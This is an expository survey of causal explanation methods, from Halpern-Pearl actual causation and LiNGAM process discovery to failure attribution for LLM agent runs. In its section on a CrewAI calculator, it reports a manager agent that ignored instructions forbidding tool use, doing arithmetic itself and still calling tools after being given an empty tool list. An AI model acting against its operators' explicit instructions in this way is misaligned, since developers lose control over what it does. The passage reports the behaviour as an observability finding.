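Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be 1 if agent 1 and agent 2 notice the failure, $F_1$ and $F_2$ be 1 if they file a ticket, and $T$ be 1 if a ticket exists. The model follows Halpern's treatment of a standard example in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have hit it. Its equations are

$$F_1=N_1,\qquad F_2=N_2\wedge\neg F_1,\qquad T=F_1\vee F_2$$

The context is that both agents notice.

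| Situation | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $T$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 doesn't notice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 doesn't notice, and $F_2$ stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 doesn't notice | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row applies the simple test, under which agent 1 is not a cause. In the third row, agent 2 files nothing, as in reality, and there is no ticket, so $N_1=1$ is an actual cause of $T=1$. No such row exists for agent 2, because agent 1 still files and the ticket still exists whichever facts are held at their actual values.

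The result depends on having variables for the filings. With only $N_1$, $N_2$ and the equation $T=N_1\vee N_2$, the agents would be interchangeable, so nothing in the model could single out agent 1. An event log might well lack the information needed, because agent 2's decision not to file wouldn't be recorded unless somebody designed the log to include it. An explainer would need to know that agent 2 looked for a ticket and what it would have done without one.

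Sometimes two causes really are interchangeable, like two memory notes that impose the same cap on GreenBox's compliance score. Under the simple test, neither note is a cause, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change that. Under Halpern's definition, the two notes together are the cause and each is *part of a cause*. If the cap applied only when both notes were present, each would be a cause on its own. The difference matters to whoever maintains the agent, because removing the cap would require deleting both notes in the first case but only one in the second. Under the 2001 definition, each note was a cause in either case.

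The verdicts also depend on which alternative values the model allows. An 8 for reputation would still have left GreenBox short, but a 9 would have brought its total to 5.05. The reputation score is therefore an actual cause of the shortfall if the model allows a 9, but not if it allows at most an 8. Someone has to decide which alternatives are realistic before applying the definition.

Holding facts fixed can produce strange situations. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern uses normality to rule out this result, because an assassin who poisons the coffee without the antidote contradicts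 the story.

That remedy has to be applied carefully in the ticket example, because the decisive row there is also odd. In it, agent 2 notices the failure, finds no ticket and still doesn't file one. A modeller could reply that agents lose their connection often enough to make this normal, but that is a judgement about agents and doesn't follow from the equations.

Applying the definition can also take a lot of computation. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. With 40 other variables, there are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, possible choices for $W$. The equations are also deterministic, but an LLM may act differently on the same input, so a model of an LLM agent has to treat that randomness as part of the context.

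Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is right, and that the best anyone can do is show that one is useful. His definition is useful for explaining agents mainly because it makes people state their assumptions. It also covers several senses of dependence, because $X$ and $\varphi$ can describe whether an action occurs, when it occurs or what it contains.

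An example from Halpern and Pearl shows why the choice of $\varphi$ matters. Heavy rain in April prevents a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. In their analysis, the rain is a cause of the fire happening in June, but not of there being a fire at all. Similarly, if the manager approved an invoice a day too late for the May payment run, the delay would be a cause of the company paying in June, but not of it paying at all.

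### Explanations relative to what someone knows

A cause is not yet an explanation, because the explainee may already know about it. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to $K$, the set of contexts that the explainee considers possible. $X=x$ explains $\varphi$ to that person if it meets four conditions:

1. $\varphi$ is true in every context in $K$, so the explainee already accepts what needs explaining.
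2. In every context in $K$ where $X=x$ is true, it is a sufficient cause of $\varphi$ (a cause that may still include superfluous parts).
3. No smaller part of $X$ satisfies the second condition.
4. $X=x$ is true in at least one context in $K$ and false in at least one other, so it is possible but not already known.

They based these conditions on their earlier definition of a cause, but note that another definition in the same framework could replace it. The two versions give the same result for the ticket.

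Suppose an engineer sees the ticket without the name of the agent that filed it. The engineer knows how the agents work and considers three contexts possible: only agent 1 noticed the failure, only agent 2 did, or both did. "Agent 1 noticed the failure" is an explanation, because agent 1 is the cause in both contexts where it noticed. "Agent 2 noticed the failure" is not an explanation, because in the context where both noticed, agent 2 found the ticket and stopped, so the second condition fails.

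The statement about agent 2 can still be a *partial explanation*, and its *goodness* is the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. If the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that only agent 1 noticed, a 20% chance that only agent 2 did and a 60% chance that both did, there is an 80% chance that agent 2 noticed but only a 20% chance that its noticing caused the ticket. The goodness is therefore $0.2/0.8=0.25$ for the statement about agent 2, compared with 1 for the statement about agent 1.

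For a colleague who already knows that both agents noticed, $K$ contains only one context, so nothing can satisfy the fourth condition and there is no explanation to give. This is a formal version of the novelty test.

Some people know the facts but not how they are connected. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. An explanation for someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer should mention his job, but someone who already knows where he worked needs to be told that asbestos causes cancer. The more general version of the definition therefore allows an explanation to include part of the causal model. Like the person who knows only about the job, GreenBox knows that it sent a scan but not how the scan led to a low score.

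The definition also shows why naming a true cause may not be enough. If a forest burns down only when two arsonists both drop a match, each of them is a cause of the fire. But suppose the explainee thinks it possible that lightning started the fire and that only one arsonist dropped a match. An explanation then has to mention both arsonists, because naming only one leaves open whether that arsonist's match contributed to the fire.

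None of the four conditions requires an explanation to be true. Suppose agent 1 was offline and agent 2 filed the ticket. If the engineer doesn't know this, "agent 1 noticed the failure" still satisfies every condition, because the conditions refer only to what the engineer considers possible. Halpern and Pearl note that one could easily also require the explanation to hold in the actual context. Checking whether it does takes evidence about the run itself, such as the name of the agent that filed the ticket.

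## Finding dependencies from many recorded runs

A single recorded run can't show when the bank would have archived the file if it had accepted the loan an hour later. Thousands of runs give better evidence, because in some of them the bank did accept an hour later, and an analyst can look up when it archived the file. *The WHY in Business Processes* uses event logs in this way to find causal execution dependencies, where B depends on A if changing when A happens would change when B happens.

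Most *process discovery* software, which draws a process diagram from an event log, relies on order instead. The simplest programs count how often one activity directly follows another and draw an arrow if the count is high enough. The paper tests two discovery algorithms on the end of the loan process, where acceptance leads to both an email and the archiving of the file. The alpha algorithm treats two activities as parallel if it finds them in both orders. The heuristic algorithm ignores reversals if they are rare enough. When archiving always takes longer than emailing, no reversals occur, and both algorithms draw the misleading chain from Accept to Email to Archive.

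### Confounders, mediators and colliders

After the email and the archiving, the bank closes the application and disposes of the paperwork. These steps contain all three of the basic patterns from which larger causal graphs are built:

- **Confounder:** Accept is a common cause of Email and Archive. When the bank accepts late, both happen late, so their times are correlated although neither affects the other. The correlation disappears if an analyst compares only runs with the same acceptance time.
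- **Mediator:** CloseApplication passes on the effect of Archive to PaperDisposal. If an analyst compares only runs with the same closing time, that effect disappears too, although it is real.
- **Collider:** CloseApplication is a common effect of Email and Archive. Among applications accepted at the same time, fast emails say nothing about fast archiving. But among those that closed late, an email sent on time means that the archiving must have been slow. An analyst who studied only late closures might conclude that prompt emails hold up the archive.

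Holding a time fixed therefore removes a false dependence in the first pattern, hides a true one in the second and creates a false one in the third. The analyst has to know which way the arrows point before deciding what to hold fixed, but a correlation doesn't show this because it is the same in both directions.

### How LiNGAM chooses a direction

To find the direction, the paper uses LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. The method relies on the errors left after predicting one variable from another. If A causes B, the errors in predicting B from A come from other sources and should be unrelated to A. If B is used to predict A instead, the errors usually do depend on B.

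Suppose the bank accepts a loan either 0 or 1 hour after the process starts, with equal chance. Sending the email then takes a further 0 or 1 hours, again with equal chance. If $A$ is the time of acceptance, $e$ the time the email takes and $B$ the time when it is sent, then $B=A+e$. There are four equally likely cases:

| $A$ | $e$ | $B$ | Left over when $A$ predicts $B$ | Left over when $B$ predicts $A$ |
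|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 | 0 |

The straight line that best predicts $B$ from $A$ is $A+0.5$. Its errors, called *residuals*, are −0.5 or +0.5 with equal chance whether $A$ is 0 or 1, so they are independent of $A$. The line that best predicts $A$ from $B$ is $0.5B$. Its residuals are 0 when $B$ is 0 or 2, and −0.5 or +0.5 when $B$ is 1, so they depend on $B$. Only the direction from $A$ to $B$ fits the model of a cause plus independent noise, so LiNGAM draws the arrow that way.

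This works under four assumptions:

- **Linearity:** each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. (Later work relaxed this to other functions, as long as the noise is simply added.)
- **Non-Gaussian noise:** the noise doesn't follow a normal distribution. If $A$ and $e$ both did, the residuals would be independent in both directions and LiNGAM could not choose.
- **No cycles:** no variable affects itself through others.
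- **No unobserved common cause:** the data include every confounder.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. Suppose archiving also takes 0 or 1 hours from acceptance, independently of the email, but the log doesn't record the acceptance. If an analyst predicts the archiving time from the email time, the residuals are −0.5 or +0.5 when the email time is 0 or 2, and −1, 0 or +1 when it is 1. Predicting the email time from the archiving time gives the same pattern, so the residuals depend on the predictor in both directions. The paper claims that this cannot occur, but that is true only if nothing is missing from the data. An analyst who sees it should look for a missing cause. If the data included the acceptance time, the analyst could subtract it from the other two times, leaving two unrelated durations and no arrow between them.

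### From an event log to an annotated diagram

The method has four steps:

1. A process discovery algorithm draws a diagram from the event log. The analyst can limit this to certain *variants*, where a variant is a group of runs with the same sequence of activities.
2. For each pair of activities that occur in a given order, a program extracts their times from every run and applies LiNGAM.
3. The program compares the resulting causal graph with the diagram and looks for the three patterns.
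4. It labels each arrow in the diagram as causal or not causal, and adds causal arrows that are missing.

In the loan example, the arrow from Accept to Email is labelled causal, the arrow from Email to Archive is labelled not causal, and the program adds an arrow from Accept to Archive.

As the paper describes step 2, LiNGAM can receive only the times of Email and Archive. Accept is then missing from the data, which violates the assumption about common causes. Yet the paper reports no arrow between Email and Archive, the result expected if LiNGAM had received all three times together. A similar tool could avoid this problem by keeping possible common causes in the analysis.

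The diagram from step 1 also rules out any arrow from a later activity to an earlier one, so LiNGAM's special strength, finding the direction, adds little. It is harder to tell whether an earlier activity affects a later one or merely shares a cause with it, and for this the method depends on the shared cause being in the log.

### Simulated loans, sepsis patients and payment requests

The researchers first tested the method on simulated logs of 9,999 loan applications each. In one set, emailing took 7 to 9 seconds from acceptance and archiving took 10 to 12, so the email always came first, and both discovery algorithms drew the chain instead of the correct fork. In another set, archiving came first in 3 to 15 applications per log. That was enough for the alpha algorithm to draw the fork, but the heuristic algorithm kept drawing the chain until the researchers made the two durations overlap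 heavily. LiNGAM found the fork in every case. It also recovered the collider and the mediator in simulations of those patterns.

The researchers had generated all these times from linear equations with independent, non-Gaussian durations, so the data met LiNGAM's assumptions by design. Such data can be far from what a working bank would produce. For example, the collider's equation sets the closing time to the email time *plus* the archiving time plus about 3 seconds. If the email goes out at 6 seconds and the archiving finishes at 10, the application closes at about 19 seconds. A bank that closed applications once both steps were done would close this one at about 13. Sending the email a second earlier or later would not change that, because the archiving would still finish last. Closing would still require the email, but the closing time would depend only on whichever step finished last,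 which is not a linear relationship.

The Sepsis log contains records of 1,050 patients at a hospital. Discovery algorithms put the first three activities in a chain, from registration in the emergency room to triage (deciding how urgent the case is) to a separate sepsis triage. LiNGAM instead found that the timing of both triages depends on registration, with no direct dependency between them. The paper takes this as confirmation that registration determines both, since staff record the screening criteria for sepsis during registration.

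However, the paper also says that completing the basic triage triggers the sepsis triage, and the causal graph has no arrow for that. Plots of the times show that in many cases where the basic triage was quick, the sepsis triage came much later, perhaps because no doctor was free. This may be why the arrow is missing. A shortage of doctors could also delay several activities at once, which would make it an unobserved common cause. We can't tell whether the fork is right without independent knowledge of how the hospital worked.

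The Request-for-Payment log covers 6,886 payment requests at a university. The researchers looked at requests that employees resubmitted after an administrator rejected them. In 241 cases, the administrator and a supervisor then approved the request, and only the supervisor's approval affected when the payment step took place. In another 136 cases, a budget owner also had to approve, and the administrator's approval also affected the timing of the payment step. The researchers therefore suggest that some delays may originate with the administrator.

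That conclusion depends on how the analyst measures time. The researchers first measured it from the start of each run. When they measured it from the preceding activity instead, the extra arrow disappeared, along with every other confounder and collider pattern, leaving only arrows between neighbouring steps. An explanation that attributes a delay to the administrator should therefore state whether time was measured from the start of the run or from the preceding activity.

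The paper reports no accuracy figure for the real logs, where the true graph is unknown. It also does not test whether people can interpret the annotated diagrams and find them useful, and leaves that user study to future research.

### Merging graphs from different kinds of run

Real logs mix runs that contain different activities. In busy periods, for example, a bank might skip the credit check and set the loan amount directly after an initial screening. Those runs have no recorded time for the credit check, and LiNGAM can't handle missing values. The analyst could make one graph for each kind of run and combine them, but the combined graph would show screening as a direct cause of both the credit check and the loan amount, without showing that these are alternatives.

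*The WHY in Business Processes: Unification of Causal Process Models*, a 2025 sequel, addresses this problem. A program first sorts the runs into *partitions*, each containing all runs with the same set of activities, in any order. It then applies the LiNGAM-based method to each partition. To limit the effect of recording errors, the analyst can set a threshold. If B comes before A in no more than, say, 2% of the runs, the program doesn't allow an arrow from B to A.

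To merge the graphs, the program lists which activities each activity leads to in each partition. It compares these lists and inserts a *gateway*, a symbol that shows how the alternatives relate:

| Gateway | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Leads to all of the activities | Acceptance leads to an email and to archiving |
| XOR | Leads to exactly one of them | Screening leads to a credit check or directly to the loan amount |
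| OR | Leads to one or more of them | Acceptance leads to archiving and an email, or to archiving and a letter |

An ordinary OR gateway needs a list of the combinations that occur in the graphs. Without that list, the last example would also seem to allow an email and a letter together. The program can sometimes simplify the combinations, in this example to "archiving AND (email XOR letter)". A special OR gateway covers cases where every combination is possible, and mirror-image gateways describe activities with several causes.

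The unification paper proves that the merged graph is sound and complete relative to the partitions' graphs. *Sound* means that every dependency in the merged graph is in at least one partition's graph, and *complete* means that every dependency in a partition's graph is in the merged one. Neither property compares the merged graph with the process itself. If LiNGAM wrongly drew an arrow from Email to Archive in one partition, a complete merged graph would have to include that arrow. An explanation that cited it would be faithful to the merged graph but wrong about the bank's process.

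The researchers ran the method on three public logs and two from companies:

| Log | Runs | Variants | Partitions | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Road traffic fines | 150,370 | 231 | 35 | 22.04 |
| Sepsis | 1,050 | 846 | 16 | 10.16 |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 13,087 | 4,336 | 103 | 118.89 |
| Helpdesk | 3,664 | 972 | 51 | 14.13 |
| Equipment sterilisation | 595 | 4 | 2 | 0.26 |

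The method took about two minutes on the slowest log, which is fast enough for practical use. The evaluation measured speed but not whether the arrows were right. Partitioning also leaves less data for each graph. The Sepsis log averages only about 66 patients per partition.

The paper gives an example of how timing can mislead. A bank normally approves a loan amount soon after the credit assessment, so the time of the assessment determines the time of the approval. But if the office takes a break from 2 to 4 p.m. and the approval always happens after the break, it comes at 4 whether the assessment finishes at 2.10 or 3.40. The approval time then no longer depends on the assessment time, though the amount approved may still depend completely on the assessment.

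For such cases, the analyst can override the default and split a partition further, perhaps into runs with and without the break. This helps only if the analyst knows about the break. Even then, the graph for the runs with the break would have no arrow from the assessment to the approval, so a customer could not learn from it why the bank approved only half of the requested loan.

### The same sum, 290 times

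*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) applies these methods to LLM agents. Its test application is a calculator made with CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. A decomposer agent splits an expression into operations, a calculator agent performs them with tools, and a manager agent delegates the work. The manager's instructions forbid it to call tools itself.

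The researchers gave the application the same expression, $1+2-3\times4/5$, 290 times. They turned the trajectories into an event log in which each activity combines an agent and a tool, such as "calculator, addition". They then produced an ordinary process diagram and a causal graph with gateways.

The ordinary diagram showed that the calculator agent sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the expression has none. The logs showed that the LLM had put parentheses around parts of it. The causal graph highlighted a more serious problem. In most runs, the manager did some of the arithmetic itself instead of delegating it. The graph also had an XOR gateway after the calculator agent's division, where either that agent or the manager did the addition.

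The developer needs to know whether such a split is intended. The researchers gave an LLM the rule behind the gateway, along with the application's code and prompts, and asked it to find a matching instruction. It found a sentence telling the agents to multiply first, then divide, then add, then subtract. This explains why an addition follows the division but not why the agent changes, so the change of agent was accidental.

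To correct it, the researchers gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but the manager still called some tools. The calculator agent made all the calls only after they had also tightened the wording of the task and the manager's description. This is better causal evidence than the graph, because the researchers changed the instructions and observed a different result on the same input. But they changed both texts in the last step, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

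Fournier and colleagues also calculate how many runs such an analysis needs. If a share $p$ of runs takes one branch, estimating it to within $\pm E$ with 95% confidence requires about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

runs through the gateway. In their data, 122 runs passed through it, and a margin of 5 percentage points would have required 157. Rare branches need more. The chance of missing a branch that occurs in 1% of runs is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% only after 298 runs. For an agent whose runs take several minutes each, that could be expensive. The researchers accepted a margin of 5.66 points for their simple example, and they acknowledge that the approach still needs testing on real applications, other frameworks and more than one input.

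### What timing misses in an agent's run

The gateway that the researchers examined joins a division to an addition, but the addition doesn't use the result of the division:

| Operation | Comes after | Uses the result of |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times4=12$ | – | – |
| $12/5=2.4$ | multiplication | multiplication |
| $1+2=3$ | division | – |
| $3-2.4=0.6$ | addition | addition and division |

If the division tool had returned 24 by mistake, the agent would still have added 1 and 2 to get 3, and only the subtraction would have gone wrong. "The agent added because it had finished dividing" can be true of the timing, but the arrow from division to addition wouldn't show an engineer how a wrong number reached the result.

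The addition comes after the division because the prompt requires that order. The prompt is therefore a common cause of both steps, but it was the same in all 290 runs, so comparing them could not reveal its influence. To see that influence, a researcher would have to change the prescribed order and run the application again.

An agent's plan can vary from run to run, so it can violate LiNGAM's assumptions more directly. For example, the manager might decide at the start of a run to do the whole calculation itself. That decision would lead to both its division and its addition, but the event log records only tool calls, not the plan. A slow model server could also lengthen several steps in the same run. If the server isn't in the log either, the durations of two steps may be correlated even though neither step affects the other.

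Agents often repeat a step after an error, which violates the assumption that the dependencies contain no cycles. An analyst can remove the cycle by treating each repeat as a separate activity, such as a first search and a second search, but agents that retry many times will produce many such activities, each with few observations. The assumption that the times are non-Gaussian is easy to test.

Linearity is nearly guaranteed when an agent does its steps one at a time, because each step starts when the previous one ends. But any delay also delays every later step. If times are measured from the start of the run, a correct causal graph could therefore contain little more than the order of the agent's actions. Measuring from the previous step would remove the accumulated delay, but also the confounder and collider patterns that the method was designed to find.

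Many runs of the buyer agent on GreenBox's offer could show how often it checks past contracts after a failed certificate search, or whether it sometimes skips the search. Because none of these runs would contain a readable certificate, they could not show that one would have raised the compliance score. Runs on offers from many suppliers would include certificates, but suppliers with certificates may also be larger and better documented, so their scores might be higher for other reasons.

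*GRADE* (2026) records order and dependence separately. Its graph of a run has *execution edges*, which show which agent acted and in what order, and *dependency edges*, which show what a step relied on. The first kind comes directly from the trace. Each edge of the second kind has a grade:

- *Observed:* the trace shows the access, for example when the agent edits a named file.
- *Declared:* extra logging recorded what the step read or wrote.
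- *Inferred:* the edge rests on an assumption, the weakest being that each step used every earlier one.

In the calculator, the edge from the multiplication to the division could be at least declared if the software logged where the 12 came from. An edge from the division to the addition could only be inferred. An explainer could report these grades so an auditor would know which parts of an explanation rest on a record and which on an assumption. Even an observed edge is evidence only that a step accessed an earlier result, which may not have influenced what the step did.

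Members of the same IBM team have since studied content rather than timing. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) also builds a process diagram from many trajectories, but then analyses the text that each step produced. An LLM proposes features, such as whether an answer states a condition, to distinguish successful runs from failures. A decision tree ranks the features, and another LLM turns the best ones into additional instructions for that step. If the tree can't separate successes from failures well enough, the program leaves the prompt unchanged.

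On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web search, the added instructions raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. A feature that separates good runs from bad ones may be only a symptom. The rerun with a changed prompt is an intervention, so it shows that the new instructions helped on average, but not that the feature behind them caused any particular failure.

The order of steps is often enough when nobody needs an explanation. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact diagrams of which step directly follows which, and uses them to predict an agent's next step and its failures, and to stop bad runs early. These uses work whether a repeated search causes the failure or merely tends to precede it. But a developer who is considering a limit on searches needs to know which is true, because the limit would prevent failures only if the searches cause them.

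### Reading a causal graph

Two recent papers advise against having an LLM supply the causal graph, even if it can write a calculator's plan. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that agents may inspect data and explain the results of an analysis, but should not supply arrows, directions or causal conclusions, because nobody could tell whether an arrow came from the data or from associations in text. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) gives the LLM a somewhat larger role. It answers simple questions about whether one variable would change if somebody set another, and a separate statistical procedure uses the answers to choose among graphs. The first paper's objection applies to those answers too, unless somebody checks them against data.

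Explaining a finished graph is a smaller task, but the LLM still has to draw the right conclusions from it. Fournier, Limonad and Skarbovsky (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Causal Business Process Reasoning with LLMs*, developed yes-or-no questions to test this. They defined five situations that combine the three causal patterns with different orders of events, and tested one of them. That situation uses letters instead of activity names but has the same structure as the loan example, where Accept comes before Email and Email before Archive, but Accept causes both Email and Archive.

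Each model received these facts and answered 19 questions ten times. Some questions were about order ("Does Accept occur before Archive?"), some about causes ("Does Email cause the execution of Archive?") and four about interventions ("If we shorten Email, will Archive be shortened?"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with two questions that combine order and causes in a column of their own:

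| Model | Order | Causes | Both | Shortening | All questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 100 | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 79 |
| Merlinite 7B | 58 | 66 | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65 | 56 | 15 | 55 | 55 |

All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern of errors is still worth testing for. Four of the five models did worst on the shortening questions, where a program that always answered "no" would have scored 50%. GPT-4o correctly identified which activity caused which every time, but often failed to work out the effects of a change. A manager who asks whether faster emails would speed up the archiving needs the model to do that.

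The answer key assumes that if A causes B, shortening A always shortens B. But for the company that pays its invoices on the last day of the month, a quicker approval usually doesn't change the payment date, so a model that took the payment calendar into account would lose marks. The key also assumes that B can't happen without A. This is the necessity reading of dependence, and it doesn't follow from the paper's definition, which is based on timing.

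Fournier and colleagues also tried versions with real activities instead of letters, but only on the two open models. Merlinite's overall score rose from 63% to 89%, and Mixtral's from 79% to 89%. There was only one such version of each question, and they warn against reading much into the result. They suggest the models may have seen similar processes in training. If so, the models could have answered partly from general knowledge about banks or airports instead of from the facts they were given. A tester could check this by describing a process that departs from common practice, such as a bank that archives each application before deciding on it, and asking the same questions.

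## Finding the cause within a single run of an LLM agent

A factor that affects an agent's decisions across many runs may not have caused the decision in the run that GreenBox is asking about. Suppose the buyer agent passes 90% of offers to a human buyer after a failed certificate search, but only 60% after a successful one. As with the planted hints, if the two groups of offers are otherwise alike and a failed search never prevents a handover, the failed search caused only 30 of every 90 handovers that followed one. We can't tell from these rates whether GreenBox's handover is one of the 30.

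*Failure attribution* is the task of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Trajectory attribution* also covers successes and refusals, and involves ranking the earlier parts of a trajectory by how much they contributed to a given action. Both are difficult because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes, an LLM agent can fail without raising an error at the point where it went wrong.

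There are four main methods:

| Method | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM reads the trajectory | The task and the log | A responsible agent and step | One or more readings of the log | It blames a suspicious step that made no difference |
| An LLM traces information from step to step | The task and the log | A graph of influences and a responsible step | Several readings of the log | It mistakes a mention of earlier content for dependence on it |
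| An LLM applies a rubric | The log and a list of requirements | The requirements that the agent violated | One reading of the log | It reports a violation that didn't affect the outcome |
| A tester changes a step and reruns the agent | An agent and environment that can restart mid-run | The change in the outcome's probability | Many partial runs | The tester mistakes chance for an effect |

### Asking an LLM to read the log

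*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures of systems in which several LLM agents work together. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems for particular tasks, and people built one more by hand. Three experts read the logs and named the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled these by discussion.

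The experts were looking for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. The decisive step is then

$$t^*=\min\{t:\ Z(\tau)=1\ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}$$

This is a counterfactual test, but its result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later actions to make them correct. Suppose an agent misspells a supplier's name at step 2, fixes the spelling at step 3 and misreads the price at step 6. If step 2 and everything after it were correct, the run would succeed, so the harmless misspelling would count as the decisive error. If the real agent continued from a corrected step 2, it might still misread the price. The experts avoided such results by looking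 for the most serious mistakes, but they judged seriousness from the logs, without rerunning the agents.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, it saw the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, a binary search, it chose the half of the log that contained the mistake and repeated this until one step remained. The accuracies below are equally weighted averages across both types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task. The token counts are for the hand-built system only.

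| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

Seeing the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but it picked the decisive step less accurately than random guessing. Reading one step at a time used five times as many tokens and was only slightly more accurate than guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

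They were more useful in aggregate. All three correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system made the most decisive errors. That result could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it wouldn't help GreenBox.

### Tracing information from step to step

In one of the Who&When failures, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. They answered five, but the correct number was six. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, use this case to show how an LLM can trace an error through a log. The method has five stages:

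1. The LLM works out how the log pairs requests with results, and a program links each pair.
2. The LLM looks for later steps that use content from earlier ones.
3. It lists the steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
4. It traces where each suspicious item came from, and whether later steps adopted, worsened or corrected it.
5. It picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

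If the log is long, the LLM reads one segment in full at a time, along with summaries of the others.

At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the correct ranking. At step 16, another agent left out the film in tenth place, *Demon Slayer*, and counted the film below it instead. The error became visible at step 19, which gave the wrong total because it passed on the result of step 16. The graph therefore runs from step 12 to 16 to 19, and DeFA identifies step 16 as the cause, as the experts did.

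Anyone can check this example by adding the missing film to the count. The links in a graph are harder to check when a step involves judgement, because an agent can mention an earlier result without depending on it.

With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA named the correct agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the correct step in 52.7%. Both were the best results in a comparison with seven other methods, the next best of which found 43.5% of the steps. Deng and colleagues also ran the three original methods on GLM-5.2. Reading the whole log at once found 17.9% of the steps, reading one step at a time 27.2% and binary search 31.5%. Newer models therefore seem to explain part of the improvement since 2025, and the rest comes from the method. (The figures aren't exactly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Deng and colleagues give every failure equal weight.)

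Another option is to use an LLM only to convert the text of each step into numbers, and have a smaller model search for the faulty step. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that this approach beats LLM-based methods on Who&When while using much less computation.

### What a correct answer is worth

A program can sometimes score well at identifying the step that caused a failure without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

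The last-step rule did so well because of how the researchers label failures. Most of these agents gave up while they could still have succeeded. No single step had made success impossible, so by convention the researchers label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed the runs to look for an action that made success impossible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did hardly better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. By that measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on failures where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

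For the other 530 failures, an explanation that names a decisive step could mislead. It would be more accurate to say that the agent stopped too early and to list what it still could have done.

Researchers can also create failures whose cause they already know. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that began as successful runs. Its creators inserted one error into each run and kept the runs that then failed. The labels therefore have causal evidence behind them, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the whole log at once, it found the correct step in 69.7% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. The runs also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show why the scores differ. It does show that a high score on inserted errors is a poor guide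 to how well a method will find natural ones.

### Rubrics and the 49% figure

A rubric replaces the open question "what went wrong?" with specific ones. *From Features to Actions* used GPT-5 to judge 50 runs of an airline service agent against six requirements, including choosing suitable tools, recovering from errors, and keeping track of the state of the task, such as which flight the customer had booked. GPT-5 was not told whether the agent had succeeded.

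The paper reports that tracking errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and that they reduced the probability of success by 49%. Both figures come from the same four counts, which can be worked out from the published percentages:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tracking error | 10 | 6 |
| No tracking error | 9 | 25 |

Tracking errors occurred in 10 of 19 failed runs (53%) and 6 of 31 successful ones (19%), which gives the ratio of 2.7. The agent succeeded in 6 of 16 runs with a tracking error (37.5%) and 25 of 34 without one (73.5%), so its success rate was 36 percentage points, or 49%, lower in runs with an error. The 49% describes the same association as the ratio and adds no further evidence. These counts add up to 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's summary of the runs gives 22 and 28.

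If tracking errors were unrelated to failure, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time. The researchers examined six requirements, so the chance that at least one would show such a difference is about 15%, assuming the requirements are independent.

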